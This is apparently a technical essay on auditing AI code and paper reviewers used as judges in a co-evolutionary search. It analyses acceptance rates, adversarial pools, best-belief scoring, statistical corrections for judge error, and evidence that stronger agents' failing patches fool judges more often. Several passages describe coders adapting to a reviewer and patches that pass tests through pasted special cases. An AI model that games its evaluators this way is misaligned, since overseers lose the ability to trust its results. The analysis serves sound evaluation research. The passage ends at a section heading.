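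No published study measures co-adaptation between coders and reviewers, but Iacob and colleagues report something close to it for scientific papers. In their search, one agent writes machine-learning papers and another accepts or rejects them. The reviewer's anchor is APReS, a dataset of human-written papers with accept and reject decisions.

In one experiment, the reviewer was never replaced. By the end, it accepted all 75 of the writer's validation papers, but it agreed with the human decisions on only 78 percent of the anchor papers it judged. When replacement was allowed, the reviewer in place still accepted about 90 percent of the writer's papers, but agreement with the human decisions rose to 91 percent. Replacement seems to have improved the reviewer without making it much harder for papers to get accepted. However, the two acceptance rates come from different reviewers, and the second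 has a margin of error of almost 14 points.

The best reviewer from a baseline search, in which the evaluators that guide the search never change, accepted 45 percent of 100 human-written papers. It accepted 64, 81 and 86 percent of the papers from three AI writers, which gives the published range of 1.42 to 1.91 times the human rate.

The writers work from the titles and abstracts of papers in the same dataset, so it would be surprising if their versions deserved acceptance more often than the originals. But no human experts read those versions, so it isn't known how much of the difference is bias. The reviewer may favor text from GPT-5.5 in general, since it and the writers all use that model. This seems more likely than a writer having adapted to this particular reviewer, because the two writers with the highest acceptance rates came from a different search with other reviewers.

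Code is a more favorable case because a patch has to pass tests as well as satisfy the reviewer. Even if the reviewer accepted all of a coder's patches, the test score would still show how many of them worked. The analogy is closest for maintainability, which the tests don't check.

### Rewarding reviewers for rejecting accepted work

To make reviewers harder on AI-written work, Iacob and colleagues add an adversarial pool. When a reviewer loses its seat, the outputs it had accepted go into the pool, and later candidates for the seat earn credit for rejecting them. The score becomes

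$$Q_P(e) = \frac{p_+(e)}{2} + \frac{p_-(e)}{4} + \frac{r_P(e)}{4},$$

where $p_+$ is the share of good anchor items that reviewer *e* accepts, $p_-$ is the share of bad anchor items it rejects, and $r_P$ is the share of the pool it rejects. (The search uses cautious best-belief estimates of all three.) A reviewer that rejects everything scores 0.5, and so does one that accepts everything, so neither extreme pays.

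For papers, the pool had the intended effect. The resulting reviewer accepted 32 percent of the human-written test papers and 29 to 31 percent of those from the two writers in its own search. But it accepted only 10 percent of papers from the baseline's writer, so its equal treatment of human and AI work doesn't extend to every AI writer.

The new reviewer also rejected more good human papers. People had accepted half of the 100 test papers, so we can calculate each reviewer's errors from the published accuracy and acceptance rates. The search's earlier best all-round reviewer, with 84 percent accuracy, accepted 38 of the 50 good papers and 4 of the 50 bad ones. The new one, with 80 percent accuracy, accepted 31 good papers and 1 bad one. It therefore made three fewer false accepts but seven more false rejects.

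Using the pool assumes that a better reviewer would reject every output a former reviewer accepted. That may be reasonable for AI-written papers, but it is often wrong for code, because many accepted patches are correct. Iacob and colleagues say that they also used a pool on DeepSWE, although a passage in their appendix describes promotion there as checking reviewers only on the anchor. From their published counts, I estimate only the share of accepted patches that had passed the hidden tests, which was 88 percent (about 906 of 1,027) for the six reviewers seated before the last one.

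 That makes the pool a poor list of mistakes, at least by the standard of the tests.

The formula itself is well balanced. Suppose a reviewer accepts a share *a* of good patches and rejects a share *b* of bad ones, in the anchor and the pool alike, and a share *g* of the pool is good. Then $r_P = g(1-a) + (1-g)b$, and the score simplifies to

$$Q_P = \frac{2-g}{4}(a+b) + \frac{g}{4}.$$

This ranks reviewers in the same order as balanced accuracy, $(a+b)/2$, whatever *g* is. The pool can change the winner only if some reviewers treat the coder's patches differently from the anchor's. With 88 percent good patches in the pool, the reward for such a difference mostly goes to the wrong behavior. Rejecting one more percentage point of the good patches adds 0.22 points to the score, while rejecting one more point of the bad ones adds 0.03. These are the scores of some imaginary reviewers:

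| Reviewer | Good anchor patches accepted | Bad anchor patches rejected | Pool rejected | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right | 100% | 100% | 12% | 0.78 |
| Right on the anchor, rejects the whole pool | 100% | 100% | 100% | 1.00 |
| Equally accurate everywhere | 85% | 85% | 23% | 0.70 |
| Less accurate, rejects half the pool at random | 80% | 80% | 50% | 0.73 |

A reviewer that makes no mistakes ranks below one that rejects every patch in the pool, and the fourth reviewer ranks above the third despite being worse on the anchor. To exploit this, a reviewer would have to distinguish the coder's patches from the anchor's. It couldn't do this by task, since both sets of patches address the same tasks, but it might be able to by GPT-6 Astra's coding style. The last DeepSWE reviewer rejected most of the correct patches it judged, which is consistent with this incentive, though a stricter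 way of reviewing could have the same result.

A simple remedy would be to admit to the pool only patches that failed the tests. Iacob and colleagues describe no such filter. Their algorithm fills the pool with whatever the replaced reviewer had accepted, and the formula has no term for test results. The search already has those results, so a filter would take almost no extra work. But the pool would be small, because the six reviewers accepted only about 121 failing patches in total, one reviewer accepted just one, and each replacement rebuilds the pool from the replaced reviewer's acceptances alone.

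The only published experiments that remove the pool are on papers and mathematical proofs. For proofs, the best grader matched human grades on 67.3 percent of 548 items with the pool and 58.8 percent without it, but the uncertainty ranges overlap widely. A grader can therefore do well with a pool that may contain some correct proofs. Testing whether a code reviewer can do the same when nearly nine tenths of the pool passes the tests would require a separate comparison on DeepSWE.

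A test filter would also limit what a reviewer can learn from the pool. The username patch with the pasted special cases passes every test, so the filter would leave it out, even though a reviewer with a maintainer's standards should learn to reject patches like it. To include it, someone would first have to judge which of the accepted, working patches a maintainer would turn down.

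## Auditing the reviewer against its labelled patches

With or without a pool, the anchor has the most influence on which reviewer is chosen. An anchor score is easy to misread even if the labels are correct and the anchor's patches resemble the coder's, because the score also depends on luck and the amount of testing.

### Scores that take no skill

A reviewer that gives every patch the same verdict would score 0.5, with or without the adversarial pool, if the score were calculated from its true success rates. The search uses best-belief estimates instead, so such a reviewer's score starts lower and approaches 0.5 as results come in. The table shows how an always-accepting reviewer would do. The last row covers all 114 validation patches in the DeepSWE anchor.

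| Anchor results, half on good patches | Best-belief on the anchor alone | Score with a pool |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| 40 | 0.37 | 0.43 |
| 114 | 0.42 | 0.48 |

### Reading the DeepSWE scores

Iacob and colleagues report that the seated reviewer's anchor score on DeepSWE rose from 0.03 at the start to 0.48 by the last replacement. If these were accuracies, the first reviewer would have been wrong 97 percent of the time and the last one would be slightly worse than a coin. But they are cautious lower estimates, which depend on the number of results as well as on skill. For *n* results with *S* successes, best-belief is roughly

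$$M - 1.64\sqrt{\frac{M(1-M)}{n+3}}, \qquad M = \frac{S+1}{n+2}.$$

For a reviewer that is right about 70 percent of the time, the deduction is about 16 points after 20 results and 7 or 8 points after 100. A score of 0.48 could therefore come from 11 correct verdicts in 16 (69 percent), 19 in 30 (63 percent) or 64 in 114 (56 percent).

Iacob and colleagues don't publish the counts, and it isn't clear whether these scores include the pool. If they do, a reviewer that accepted every patch would score 0.48 on the whole anchor, the same as the final reviewer. The final reviewer doesn't accept everything, since it rejected most of the coder's patches, but we couldn't tell that from its anchor score alone.

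The early scores are probably low because the search had tested those reviewers so little. Four of the seven reviewers seated after the first one have a final score of 0.22. On the anchor alone, a reviewer with that score and a full 114 results would have been right only 28 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for accepting everything. Broken output could explain part of this, because the search counts answers it can't parse as wrong. But the first replacement's score rose from 0.12 when it took the seat to 0.22 at the end of its last period there. Its code and instructions hadn't changed, so more results or a change of pool must have raised the score.

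Some of the climb from 0.03 to 0.48 may well be real improvement. Without the counts, we can't tell how much.

### Five right answers

Best-belief is supposed to guard against small samples, but it does so less well than one might expect. The challenger with five correct verdicts out of five in the earlier example has

$$BB_{0.05} = 0.05^{1/6} \approx 0.607.$$

A seated reviewer would lose its seat with 14 correct out of 20, a best-belief of 0.513, or with 68 correct out of 100, a best-belief of 0.599. It would need 16 out of 20 or 69 out of 100 to stay. A record of five correct out of five does so well because the calculation starts by treating every success rate as equally likely, so after five straight successes, rates close to 100 percent look the most plausible.

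A reviewer that always accepts gets five out of five whenever its first five anchor patches are all good, which happens about one time in 32. If 22 such challengers are each tested on their own random patches, there is about a one-half chance that at least one gets a perfect record. If they all start with the same five patches, either all of them get a perfect record or none does. This matters in practice because most of the reviewers seated on DeepSWE accepted nearly everything.

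One remedy is to estimate the success rates on good and bad patches separately and average them. The lucky challenger then gets 0.607 for good patches and 0.05 for bad ones, because it has reviewed none of the latter. Its average is 0.33. A seated reviewer with 7 out of 10 on each kind gets 0.44 and keeps its seat. The formula with the pool already separates the two kinds, so it is safer here than best-belief on the anchor alone.

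A more thorough remedy is to test the current reviewer and the leading challengers on every labelled patch in the anchor before any replacement. A reviewer that accepts every patch would then get exactly half of them right, even if it got the first five right by luck. On Polyglot, this would take at most 100 reviewer calls per candidate, less than 1 percent of the search's 12,288 evaluations.

### How much 100 patches can tell

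Even a complete test on 100 patches is imprecise. The usual 95 percent margin of error for an accuracy $\hat{p}$ measured on *n* independent patches is

$$\pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n}}.$$

If the reviewer gives correct verdicts on 80 of 100 patches, the margin of error is about 8 points, so its true accuracy could plausibly be from 72 to 88 percent. The false-accept rate comes from only the 50 bad patches, so a measured rate of 20 percent has a margin of 11 points. Reducing the margin on overall accuracy to 5 points would take about 250 patches.

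When two reviewers judge the same patches, only the patches that exactly one of them judges correctly help to compare them. Iacob and colleagues tested paper reviewers on 100 held-out papers. The best reviewer from the baseline search was right on 88, and the specialist from the Red Queen search was right on 84. The evidence for a real difference would be strongest if exactly one reviewer was right on just four papers, and it was the baseline's reviewer each time. Even then, chance alone would produce a split that lopsided one time in eight, so these results don't establish which reviewer is better.

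The margin of error is wider still when items are related. The best proof grader, mentioned earlier, agreed with human grades on 67.3 percent of 548 proofs. If the proofs were independent, the margin would be about 4 points. But the proofs address only 20 problems, and a grader that misunderstands one problem may misgrade many of its proofs. Iacob and colleagues allowed for this by resampling whole problems, which gave an interval from 57.6 to 76.9 percent. The 548 proofs are about as informative as 90 independent ones. An audit on DeepSWE should likewise resample whole repositories, because each task supplies two patches and tasks from the same repository may share difficulties.

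### Picking the best of many

Suppose that *m* reviewers all have the same true accuracy *p*, and a search tests each on the same *n* patches and keeps the one with the highest score. On average, the winner's measured accuracy will exceed its true accuracy by about

$$c_m\sqrt{1-\rho}\,\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the reviewers' results and $c_m$ is the expected highest value among *m* draws from a standard normal distribution (1.87 for 20 draws). If 20 reviewers have a true accuracy of 70 percent and independent errors, the best one will appear to have about 78 percent on 114 patches. With 82 reviewers, one for each workspace in the DeepSWE archive, it will appear to have about 80 percent. Reviewers in one search descend from common ancestors and probably make many of the same mistakes. A correlation of 0.75 would halve the inflation.

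The inflation can also build up over generations, because descendants inherit any rule that happened to suit a few validation patches, and the search then tests them on the same patches.

Best-belief lowers scores, but it doesn't fully correct for this. Even if selection left each estimate's 5 percent risk unchanged, the proof by Iacob and colleagues would guarantee only a 45 percent chance that the estimates for all 11 replacements on DeepSWE hold at once.

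### What an audit should report

An audit should start by counting the good and bad patches that the reviewer accepted and rejected. On 50 good and 50 bad patches, a reviewer that accepts all the good ones and 30 of the bad ones is 70 percent accurate, the same as a reviewer that accepts 20 good ones and no bad ones. Accuracy doesn't distinguish the first reviewer, which accepts most of the bad patches, from the second, which rejects most of the good ones. The audit should also keep a separate count of answers that the program can't parse, because they need a different fix.

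Shen publishes all four counts for the merge-conflict judge, so readers can work out how uncertain the judge's error rates are. The judge accepted none of the 111 bad resolutions, which is compatible with a true false-accept rate of up to about 3 percent. Shen also accounts for the cases left out, which readers need in order to tell whether an audit dropped the difficult ones. Five merge tools and 180 conflicts give 900 possible cases, of which 273 had no usable human label and 253 had no resolution to judge. Shen removed another 82 for technical reasons and tested the judge on the remaining 292.

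Separate error rates also make it possible to correct a judge's acceptance rate. If a judge accepts a share *A* of all patches, including a share *a* of the good ones and *f* of the bad ones, the share of patches that are really good is

$$\frac{A-f}{a-f}.$$

The Google judge described earlier accepted 285 of 504 patches that passed their tests, or 57 percent. When Shi and colleagues compared its verdicts with human ones on a sample of these patches, it had accepted 93 percent of the valid patches and 31 percent of the invalid ones. With these rates, the formula gives a true share of valid patches of about 41 percent. But the 31 percent comes from only 71 invalid patches, and its margin of error alone would allow a true share from 29 to 50 percent.

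The audit should then run other reviewers on the same patches, including the two that always give the same answer, the reviewer from before the search, and a crude rule such as accepting every diff shorter than the median. An evolved reviewer that can't beat the crude rule may have learned little about code. People are another useful comparison. Shi and colleagues' raters agreed with their eventual consensus at an average kappa of 0.76, against 0.57 for the judge, though the raters had an advantage because they helped form that consensus.

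Iacob and colleagues do publish this kind of comparison for paper reviewers. Their test set had 100 papers, half of them good. A fixed reviewing prompt from an earlier system was right on 63 and accepted only 13, which implies that it accepted no bad papers and that all 37 of its mistakes were rejections of good ones. The evolved reviewers were right on 80 to 84, and all of the gain came from accepting more good papers.

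The final measurement needs labeled patches that were not used in the search. The researchers should choose the reviewer and the measures first, then run the reviewer on the held-out split once. If they test all eight DeepSWE reviewers on that split and report the best result, the split becomes another validation set. If they look at the errors, improve the reviewer and test again, the second result is no longer an independent check.

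Several people should also relabel a sample without seeing the reviewer's verdicts. The sample should include patches where the reviewer and the label agree, because rechecking only the disagreements can only raise the reviewer's score. Suppose a reviewer matches 80 of 100 labels, and the new raters side with it on 8 of the 20 disagreements. Its accuracy then appears to be 88 percent. If the raters also recheck 20 of the 80 agreements and find 2 wrong labels, there are probably about 8 wrong labels among all 80, and the estimate returns to 80 percent.

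Overall figures can hide a weakness in one programming language or type of change. Of the 48 bugs in Shi and colleagues' test, 44 were in C++, three in Go and one in Java, so the result is almost no guide to performance on Go or Java. *CR-Bench* (Pereira, Sinha and colleagues, 2026) labels each bug by its cause, impact and severity, so that a test can show whether a reviewer finds minor coding slips but misses serious security faults. A language model assigns those labels, so they need checking too. With only 20 patches in a category, an accuracy of 80 percent has a margin of error of about 18 points, so the breakdown can reveal a gross failure but not a small difference.

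A correct verdict can also rest on a wrong reason. A reviewer that rejects the username patch for lacking comments gets the same credit as one that notices the patch fixes only one of the two validators. To tell them apart, an audit could adapt the method in *Code Review Agent Benchmark*, which gives the reviewer's comments to a coding agent, has it revise the patch, and then runs tests based on what a human reviewer had asked for. The audit would use the reviewer's objections and the task's hidden tests. The coding agent might find the second validator without help, though, so the audit should also measure how often it succeeds with no review.

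The same reviewer may give different verdicts on the same patch. Running it several times on each patch shows how often this happens, but three runs on 100 patches provide less evidence than one run on 300 different patches. Repeating the whole search also matters, because each search yields only one lineage of winning reviewers, and a second search might produce a much better or worse lineage.

### The published code reviewers

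Iacob and colleagues did much of the preparation for such an audit by balancing both anchors and reserving part of each for a final test. However, they report no held-out accuracy for any code reviewer in their text or tables.

| Check | CRAVE pull requests (Polyglot search) | Test-labeled patches (DeepSWE search) |
|---|---|---|
| Score during the search | None for the three promoted reviewers | Cautious estimates, 0.03 to 0.48 |
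| Counts of false accepts and false rejects | None on the anchor | None on the anchor |
| Starting reviewer on the same patches | No result | Only its score of 0.03 |
| Held-out test | 100 reserved, no result | 56 reserved, no result |
| Fresh human labels | None described | None described |
| Breakdown by language or type of change | None | None |
| Searches with the full method | One | One |

The only published evidence of the Polyglot reviewers' skill is that each had the highest best-belief when the search promoted it. That could reflect a large lead on many pull requests or good luck on the first five. Their rules are public and look sensible, but that doesn't guarantee accurate verdicts.

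Iacob and colleagues could fill in several of these cells with little extra work. The missing counts are already in the search's records. Testing the first and last reviewers on the reserved patches would take 312 reviews, most of them single calls to a model. The DeepSWE part has only 28 good and 28 bad patches, so a reviewer would need at least 36 correct verdicts, or 64 percent, to be distinguishable from chance at the usual 5 percent significance level.

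## Auditing the reviewer on the patches it judges

Other models wrote those reserved patches, so a good result on them might not carry over to the verdicts that steer the search. Those verdicts are on patches by coders that run on GPT-6 Astra and keep changing. Iacob and colleagues therefore compared each verdict from the DeepSWE search with the patch's test result.

### Seven reviewers compared with the tests

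The table lists the seven reviewers that followed the starting one, in order of use. The last column gives balanced accuracy, calculated from the published figures as the average of the share of passing patches accepted and the share of failing patches rejected. A reviewer that always gives the same verdict scores 50 percent.

| Reviewer | Anchor score | Patches judged | Failing patches | Passing accepted | Failing accepted | Balanced accuracy |
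|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1st | 0.22 | 230 | 26 | 95.6% | 100.0% | 48% |
| 2nd | 0.19 | 39 | 1 | 100.0% | 100.0% | 50% |
| 3rd | 0.22 | 150 | 14 | 94.1% | 92.9% | 51% |
| 4th | 0.22 | 262 | 37 | 91.6% | 83.8% | 54% |
| 5th | 0.22 | 232 | 33 | 88.9% | 81.8% | 54% |
| 6th | 0.36 | 201 | 25 | 92.0% | 92.0% | 50% |
| 7th (last) | 0.48 | 1,181 | 298 | 35.0% | 20.8% | 57% |

The first six reviewers accepted nearly every patch. The first rejected only nine, all of which had passed the tests. The sixth had the second-highest anchor score but accepted failing patches just as often as passing ones. The only reviewer that clearly distinguished the two groups had the highest anchor score. Among the other six, reviewers with higher anchor scores didn't give better verdicts, though most of the six saw too few failing patches for a reliable ranking.

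These are the last reviewer's verdicts as counts, worked out from the percentages:

| | Passed the tests | Failed the tests | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted | 309 | 62 | 371 |
| Rejected | 574 | 236 | 810 |
| Total | 883 | 298 | 1,181 |

About 83 percent of the patches the reviewer accepted had passed the tests, but so had about 71 percent of the patches it rejected. Its verdicts matched the test results on only 46 percent of patches. Accepting every patch would have matched them on 75 percent, the share of all judged patches that passed.

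A search can still use a reviewer like this if better coders get higher acceptance rates. They do, but acceptance rates differ much less than test pass rates. If one coder passes the tests on 80 percent of its patches and another on 70 percent, the last reviewer would accept about 32.2 percent of the first coder's patches and 30.7 percent of the second's. That gap would exceed its margin of error only with roughly 8,000 patches from each coder, compared with about 140 when using test results.

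The rows of the table aren't fully comparable, because the reviewers judged different patches. A quarter of the patches the last reviewer judged failed the tests, compared with an eighth for the other reviewers. Iacob and colleagues therefore looked at 337 patches that both the last reviewer and an earlier one had judged. The last reviewer accepted 19 percent of the failing patches in this set, while its predecessors accepted 85 percent. It also accepted far fewer of the passing ones, 47 percent compared with 89 percent. Balanced accuracy rose from 0.52 to 0.64. The 95 percent interval for the drop in false accepts runs from 12 to 80 percentage points, so it's fairly certain that false accepts fell, but unclear by how much.

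The 0.64 probably overstates how well the last reviewer performs. If the 337 patches are among the 1,181 it judged, subtraction gives its results on the other 844. Iacob and colleagues don't report how many of the 337 were failures, but if the share was anywhere from 5 to 50 percent, the reviewer's balanced accuracy on the other 844 is about 54 percent. No earlier reviewer had judged those 844 patches, so many of them are probably newer.

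### What the tests can't settle

All of these figures treat the test result as the right answer. That is fair if the reviewer is meant to replace the tests, and the last reviewer is a poor substitute for them. But if it is meant to add a maintainer's criterion, its rejections of 574 passing patches could be right or wrong. Some of those patches may resemble the username fix with the pasted special cases.

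METR estimated that maintainers would reject about half of the patches that pass tests. If that rate held here, about 440 of the 883 passing patches would deserve rejection. But there is little reason to think the last reviewer found them, because its anchor rewarded agreement with tests and the adversarial pool may have made it stricter with the coders' patches in general.

Maintainers could settle this by judging 100 passing patches that the reviewer accepted and 100 that it rejected, without seeing its verdicts. If they would merge 60 percent of the first group and 30 percent of the second, the reviewer is finding something that the tests miss. If they would merge about the same share of both, the reviewer's strictness adds nothing. A sample of this size would usually detect a difference of 20 percentage points. They could also check the 62 failing patches that the reviewer accepted, because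 some may be correct but have failed an overly specific test.

### Correcting an acceptance rate

The formula that the previous section applied to Google's judge estimates how many patches are good from how many a reviewer accepts. It comes from counting the two ways in which a patch can be accepted. If *g* is the share of patches that are good, and *a* and *f* are again the shares of good and bad patches that the reviewer accepts, its overall acceptance rate is

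$$A = a\,g + f\,(1-g), \qquad\text{so}\qquad g = \frac{A-f}{a-f}.$$

*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) derives the correction this way and traces it to a 1978 paper by Rogan and Gladen, who developed it for medical screening tests.

The formula needs a reviewer that accepts good patches more often than bad ones, as *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) states explicitly. The first DeepSWE reviewer fails this condition because it accepted 95.6 percent of passing patches and 100 percent of failing ones. For the sixth, the formula's denominator is practically zero. No correction can help when the verdicts contain no information about patch quality. *Catching One in Five* (2026) makes a similar point about a judge that monitors a deployed agent and recognizes only about a fifth of known problem types. Even if such a judge reports no problems,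 the true problem rate could be almost anything, and only independent human labels can narrow it down.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that a small denominator magnifies every error, even when the condition holds. For the last DeepSWE reviewer, *a* − *f* is only 0.142. On 200 new patches, the margin of error on its acceptance rate would be about 6 points. Dividing by 0.142 increases that margin to 45 points, even if we knew *a* and *f* exactly.

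The correction works much better with a judge that rarely errs. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), GPT-5.4 judged whether pairs of comments from different reviewers of a scientific paper were similar. On 164 pairs with known answers, it recognized 61 of the 70 similar ones and 91 of the 94 dissimilar ones, so the correction's denominator was 0.84. To account for uncertainty in its confidence interval, the study resampled whole papers and both error rates 10,000 times. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a formula for such an interval and a way to allocate the labeled examples to narrow it.

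The GPT-5.4 correction still assumes that its error rates were the same across all 65,704 pairs it judged. In a search for better coders, the equivalent assumption is that the reviewer makes the same errors on every version of the coder. If *a* and *f* change by $\Delta a$ and $\Delta f$ and the correction uses the old values, its result will be wrong by

$$\frac{g\,\Delta a + (1-g)\,\Delta f}{a-f}.$$

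The table applies this to the last DeepSWE reviewer. In every row, 75 percent of the new coder's patches are really good.

| Good patches accepted | Bad patches accepted | Overall acceptance rate | Corrected estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 35% (unchanged) | 20.8% (unchanged) | 31.5% | 75% |
| 35% (unchanged) | 25% | 32.5% | 82% |
| 30% | 20.8% (unchanged) | 27.7% | 49% |
| 40% | 30% | 37.5% | 118% |

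In the second row, the coder appears to have improved by 7 points because its bad patches are slightly more convincing. In the third, the coder appears to have become much worse because the reviewer is a little stricter. Both results look plausible, whereas the result in the last row is impossible, which shows that the old error rates no longer apply.

### Better coders, more convincing failures

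Error rates seem to change with the coding agent. In a September 2026 study, the same judges reviewed patches from 35 coding agents, all public submissions to SWE-bench Verified. The agents used versions of the same simple controlling program with different models and settings. Their success rates on the study's 250 tasks ranged from 20 to 78 percent. GPT-5 mini, GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.5 Flash each read the bug report and the patch, without seeing the tests or the agent's name, and decided whether the patch resolved the issue. The main results exclude a fourth judge, Claude Opus 5.5, because it became unavailable partway through.

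For the median agent, GPT-5 mini and Gemini accepted about 66 percent of failing patches, and GPT-6 Sol accepted 40 percent. But GPT-6 Sol's rate for individual agents ranged from 2 to 69 percent. Agents fail on different tasks, which could explain some of this spread, so the study compared each agent's failing patches with other agents' failing patches for the same task. The better an agent was at solving tasks, the more often the judges accepted its failing patches (the rank correlations were between 0.76 and 0.87). The acceptance rate was 21 to 26 points higher for the stronger half of the agents than for the weaker half. The judges also accepted more of the stronger agents' good patches, but that increase was smaller, so they were worse at telling good patches from bad ones when the agent was stronger.

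The same pattern appeared among eight agents built on OpenHands, a different controlling program, though the follow-up used the same 250 tasks. The study also reanalyzed 15 existing evaluators of web-browsing agents. All 15 were more lenient with the strongest agent's failures than with other agents' failures on the same tasks, but the comparison included only four agents.

The cause isn't clear. Stronger agents might describe their work more persuasively. To test this, the study randomly varied whether judges also saw the agent's closing message. The message changed false acceptance by 1.5 points or less on average, which is within the range of chance. Failures might also be more convincing on tasks that many agents can solve, where a failed attempt may be nearly right. Judges did accept more failures on the web-browsing tasks when other agents had succeeded, but they accepted fewer on SWE-bench,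 so near misses aren't a general explanation either.

These results come from comparing different agents, not from tracking one coder as it improves during a search. But if the same pattern holds there, false accepts would rise as the coder improves, even if the reviewer is frozen and the coder never adapts to it.

The study also measured how such errors affect comparisons between two versions of an agent. It used 20 pairs chosen in advance and three judges, for a total of 60 comparisons. In 32 of them, the judge's errors differed detectably between the versions. In eight, the judge's verdicts showed a statistically significant improvement that the test results did not confirm. For example, when Claude Sonnet 4.5 was switched to a newer version of the controlling program and a higher effort setting, its test success rate fell by 0.4 points, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts showed a gain of 9.6 points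 (interval 3.2 to 16.0). The judges ranked the 35 agents in much the same order as the tests did, and none of them found a significant decline in a pair where the tests found a significant improvement. They were much less reliable for deciding between two similar versions, which a search has to do constantly.

When the study corrected the judges by applying error rates from the older version to the newer one, the average error in the comparison rose from 3.8 to 19.5 points, and the error grew in 59 of the 60 cases. Noise from a small denominator explains some of the increase, but the correction multiplied the error by only 1.7 for simulated judges whose errors didn't depend on the agent, compared with 5.2 for the real judges. The increase also varied by judge, and in the partial results for Claude Opus 5.5 the error rose only from 3.5 to 5.2 points.

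A judge can also apply a different standard from the reference. In the study's retail customer-service tasks, the GPT-4o agent's official success rate was 9 points lower than the Claude 3.5 Sonnet agent's, but GPT-6 Sol's verdicts put it 17.8 points higher. The instructions forbade agents to call a tool and write to the customer in the same turn. The Claude agent constantly broke this rule, and GPT-6 Sol often rejected its conversations for that reason, while the official score didn't penalize violations. A code reviewer with a maintainer's standards could likewise reverse a ranking based on tests, and it might be right to do so.

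The SWE-bench results depend on tests too. As a check, GPT-5.5 reviewed a sample of patches with access to the maintainers' fix and the test changes. It disputed the test result for 41 of 175 failing patches that most judges had accepted, and for 86 of 175 passing patches that most had rejected. It didn't dispute failures more often for stronger agents, so incorrect test results probably don't explain the main pattern. But no human has checked the patches yet, and the code and detailed data are private. GPT-6 Sol, one of the judges, also helped with much of the analysis and writing.

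### Labels from the current coder

The safest remedy is to label a random sample of the current coder's own patches. The verdicts can then make the estimate more precise without biasing it. A method called PPI++, which *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* describes, estimates the share of good patches as

$$\hat g = \bar Y + \lambda\,(A_{\text{all}} - A_{\text{sample}}).$$

Here $\bar Y$ is the share of the labeled sample that people judged good, $A_{\text{all}}$ and $A_{\text{sample}}$ are the reviewer's acceptance rates on all the patches and on the sample, and $\lambda$ is a weight. Suppose people judge 70 of 100 sampled patches good, and the reviewer accepts 34 percent of the sample but only 31 percent of all patches. The sample was probably a little better than average, so with $\lambda = 0.5$ the method lowers the estimate from 70 percent to 68.5 percent.

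If the reviewer's errors change with the coder, the errors in the sample change too, so the estimate remains valid. How much the verdicts reduce the human work of auditing depends on how informative they are, so a weak reviewer reduces it little. Based on its agreement with the tests, the last DeepSWE reviewer would get a weight of about 0.12 and reduce the number of labels needed by less than 2 percent. With 80 labeled tasks, the verdicts in the September study narrowed the interval for comparing two versions by about 5 percent.

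### Second opinions from outside the search

Other reviewers are cheaper than people and can show whether a coder's success depends on one particular reviewer. In a mathematics example from Iacob and colleagues, three graders scored proofs for 20 problems. The grader that had evolved in the same search as their best prover gave full marks to 60 percent of its proofs, while the other two gave full marks to 40 and 45 percent. For proofs from a system designed by people, all three graders gave full marks to 55 percent. The evolved prover averaged 4.33 out of 7, ahead of the other system's 4.07, but without the related grader's scores its average was 4.03, slightly below the other system's 4.08.

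With 20 problems, a gap of 15 to 20 points is only three or four proofs, and the related grader was also the most accurate of the three against human grades. But the prover's lead depended on that grader, which only became clear by comparing it with the other two. All three graders ran on GPT-5.5, so the comparison can't reveal a weakness they share.

A coding search could do the same with its stored patches. For a fixed set of tasks, it would take patches from coders at the start, middle and end of the search, shuffle them, and send them to three reviewers: the current one, the original one, and one that runs on another company's model. Suppose the current reviewer's acceptance rate is 20 percentage points higher for late patches than for early ones, while the other two reviewers' rates are only 2 points higher. The coders have then probably adapted to the current reviewer, unless it has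 learned to recognize a quality that the others miss. The original reviewer provides a fixed standard, but it is useful only if it can tell good patches from bad, and Iacob and colleagues leave it out of their comparison with the tests.

If all three acceptance rates rise together, the patches may have improved, or the judges may be getting fooled more often. The judges in the September study came from two companies, and stronger agents fooled all of them more easily. Agreement between model families is therefore weaker evidence than disagreement, and only labels can show which patches are good.

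### A continuing audit

Coders and reviewers both change during a search, so an audit at the end comes too late to guide it. An audit at every checkpoint would be a sensible minimum, with extra ones during long epochs, since the last epoch can cover a third of the budget.

Each audit would start with a random sample of the current reviewer's recent verdicts. Sampling separately from each of the four combinations of verdict and test result helps avoid missing rare combinations, but the results then need to be weighted by the size of each group. The table uses the last DeepSWE reviewer's counts with invented human judgments.

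| Group | Patches | Sampled | Judged good | Estimated good in the group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accepted, passed tests | 309 | 50 | 30 | 185 |
| Rejected, passed tests | 574 | 50 | 25 | 287 |
| Accepted, failed tests | 62 | 50 | 10 | 12 |
| Rejected, failed tests | 236 | 50 | 5 | 24 |

About 508 of the 1,181 patches (43 percent) would be good, compared with 35 percent of the sample. The reviewer would have accepted about 39 percent of the good patches and 26 percent of the bad ones.

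At least two people who know the codebase should label each patch without seeing the verdict, the test result or which coder wrote it. The sample should also include human-written patches that the project has already merged, as METR's did, to measure how strict the raters are.

The next step is to send stored patches to the original and outside reviewers, as described above. This takes no new work from the coders.

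Finally, the researchers need to write down a stopping rule before the search begins. One reasonable rule would suspend a reviewer unless the audit shows that it accepts good patches more often than bad ones, by more than the margin of error. With 100 good and 100 bad patches and acceptance rates like the last DeepSWE reviewer's, that margin is about 12 points. A second rule could suspend a reviewer when its acceptance rate rises clearly between two audits but the share of patches labeled good doesn't. Repeated audits give a useless reviewer more chances to pass by luck. With a 2.5 percent chance of passing each audit, it has a 24 percent chance of passing at least one of 11, so the threshold should be stricter when there are many audits.

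On DeepSWE, the search could have applied the first rule using the test results, rather than human labels, as the reference. All six earlier reviewers would have failed. The last reviewer would pass if its 1,181 patches were independent, but they cover at most 85 tasks, so its true margin of error is wider than a calculation that assumes independence would give.

When a reviewer fails the audit, the search can erase its verdicts, as it already does after a replacement, and rely on tests until a challenger passes. The editing agent should not see the audit labels while an audit is in use. Afterwards, the labeled patches could join the anchor, so that future reviewers are graded on the coders' own mistakes. The search would then have to retest the current reviewer and its challengers on the enlarged anchor, and the next audit would need new patches.

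## Whether the second score makes better coders

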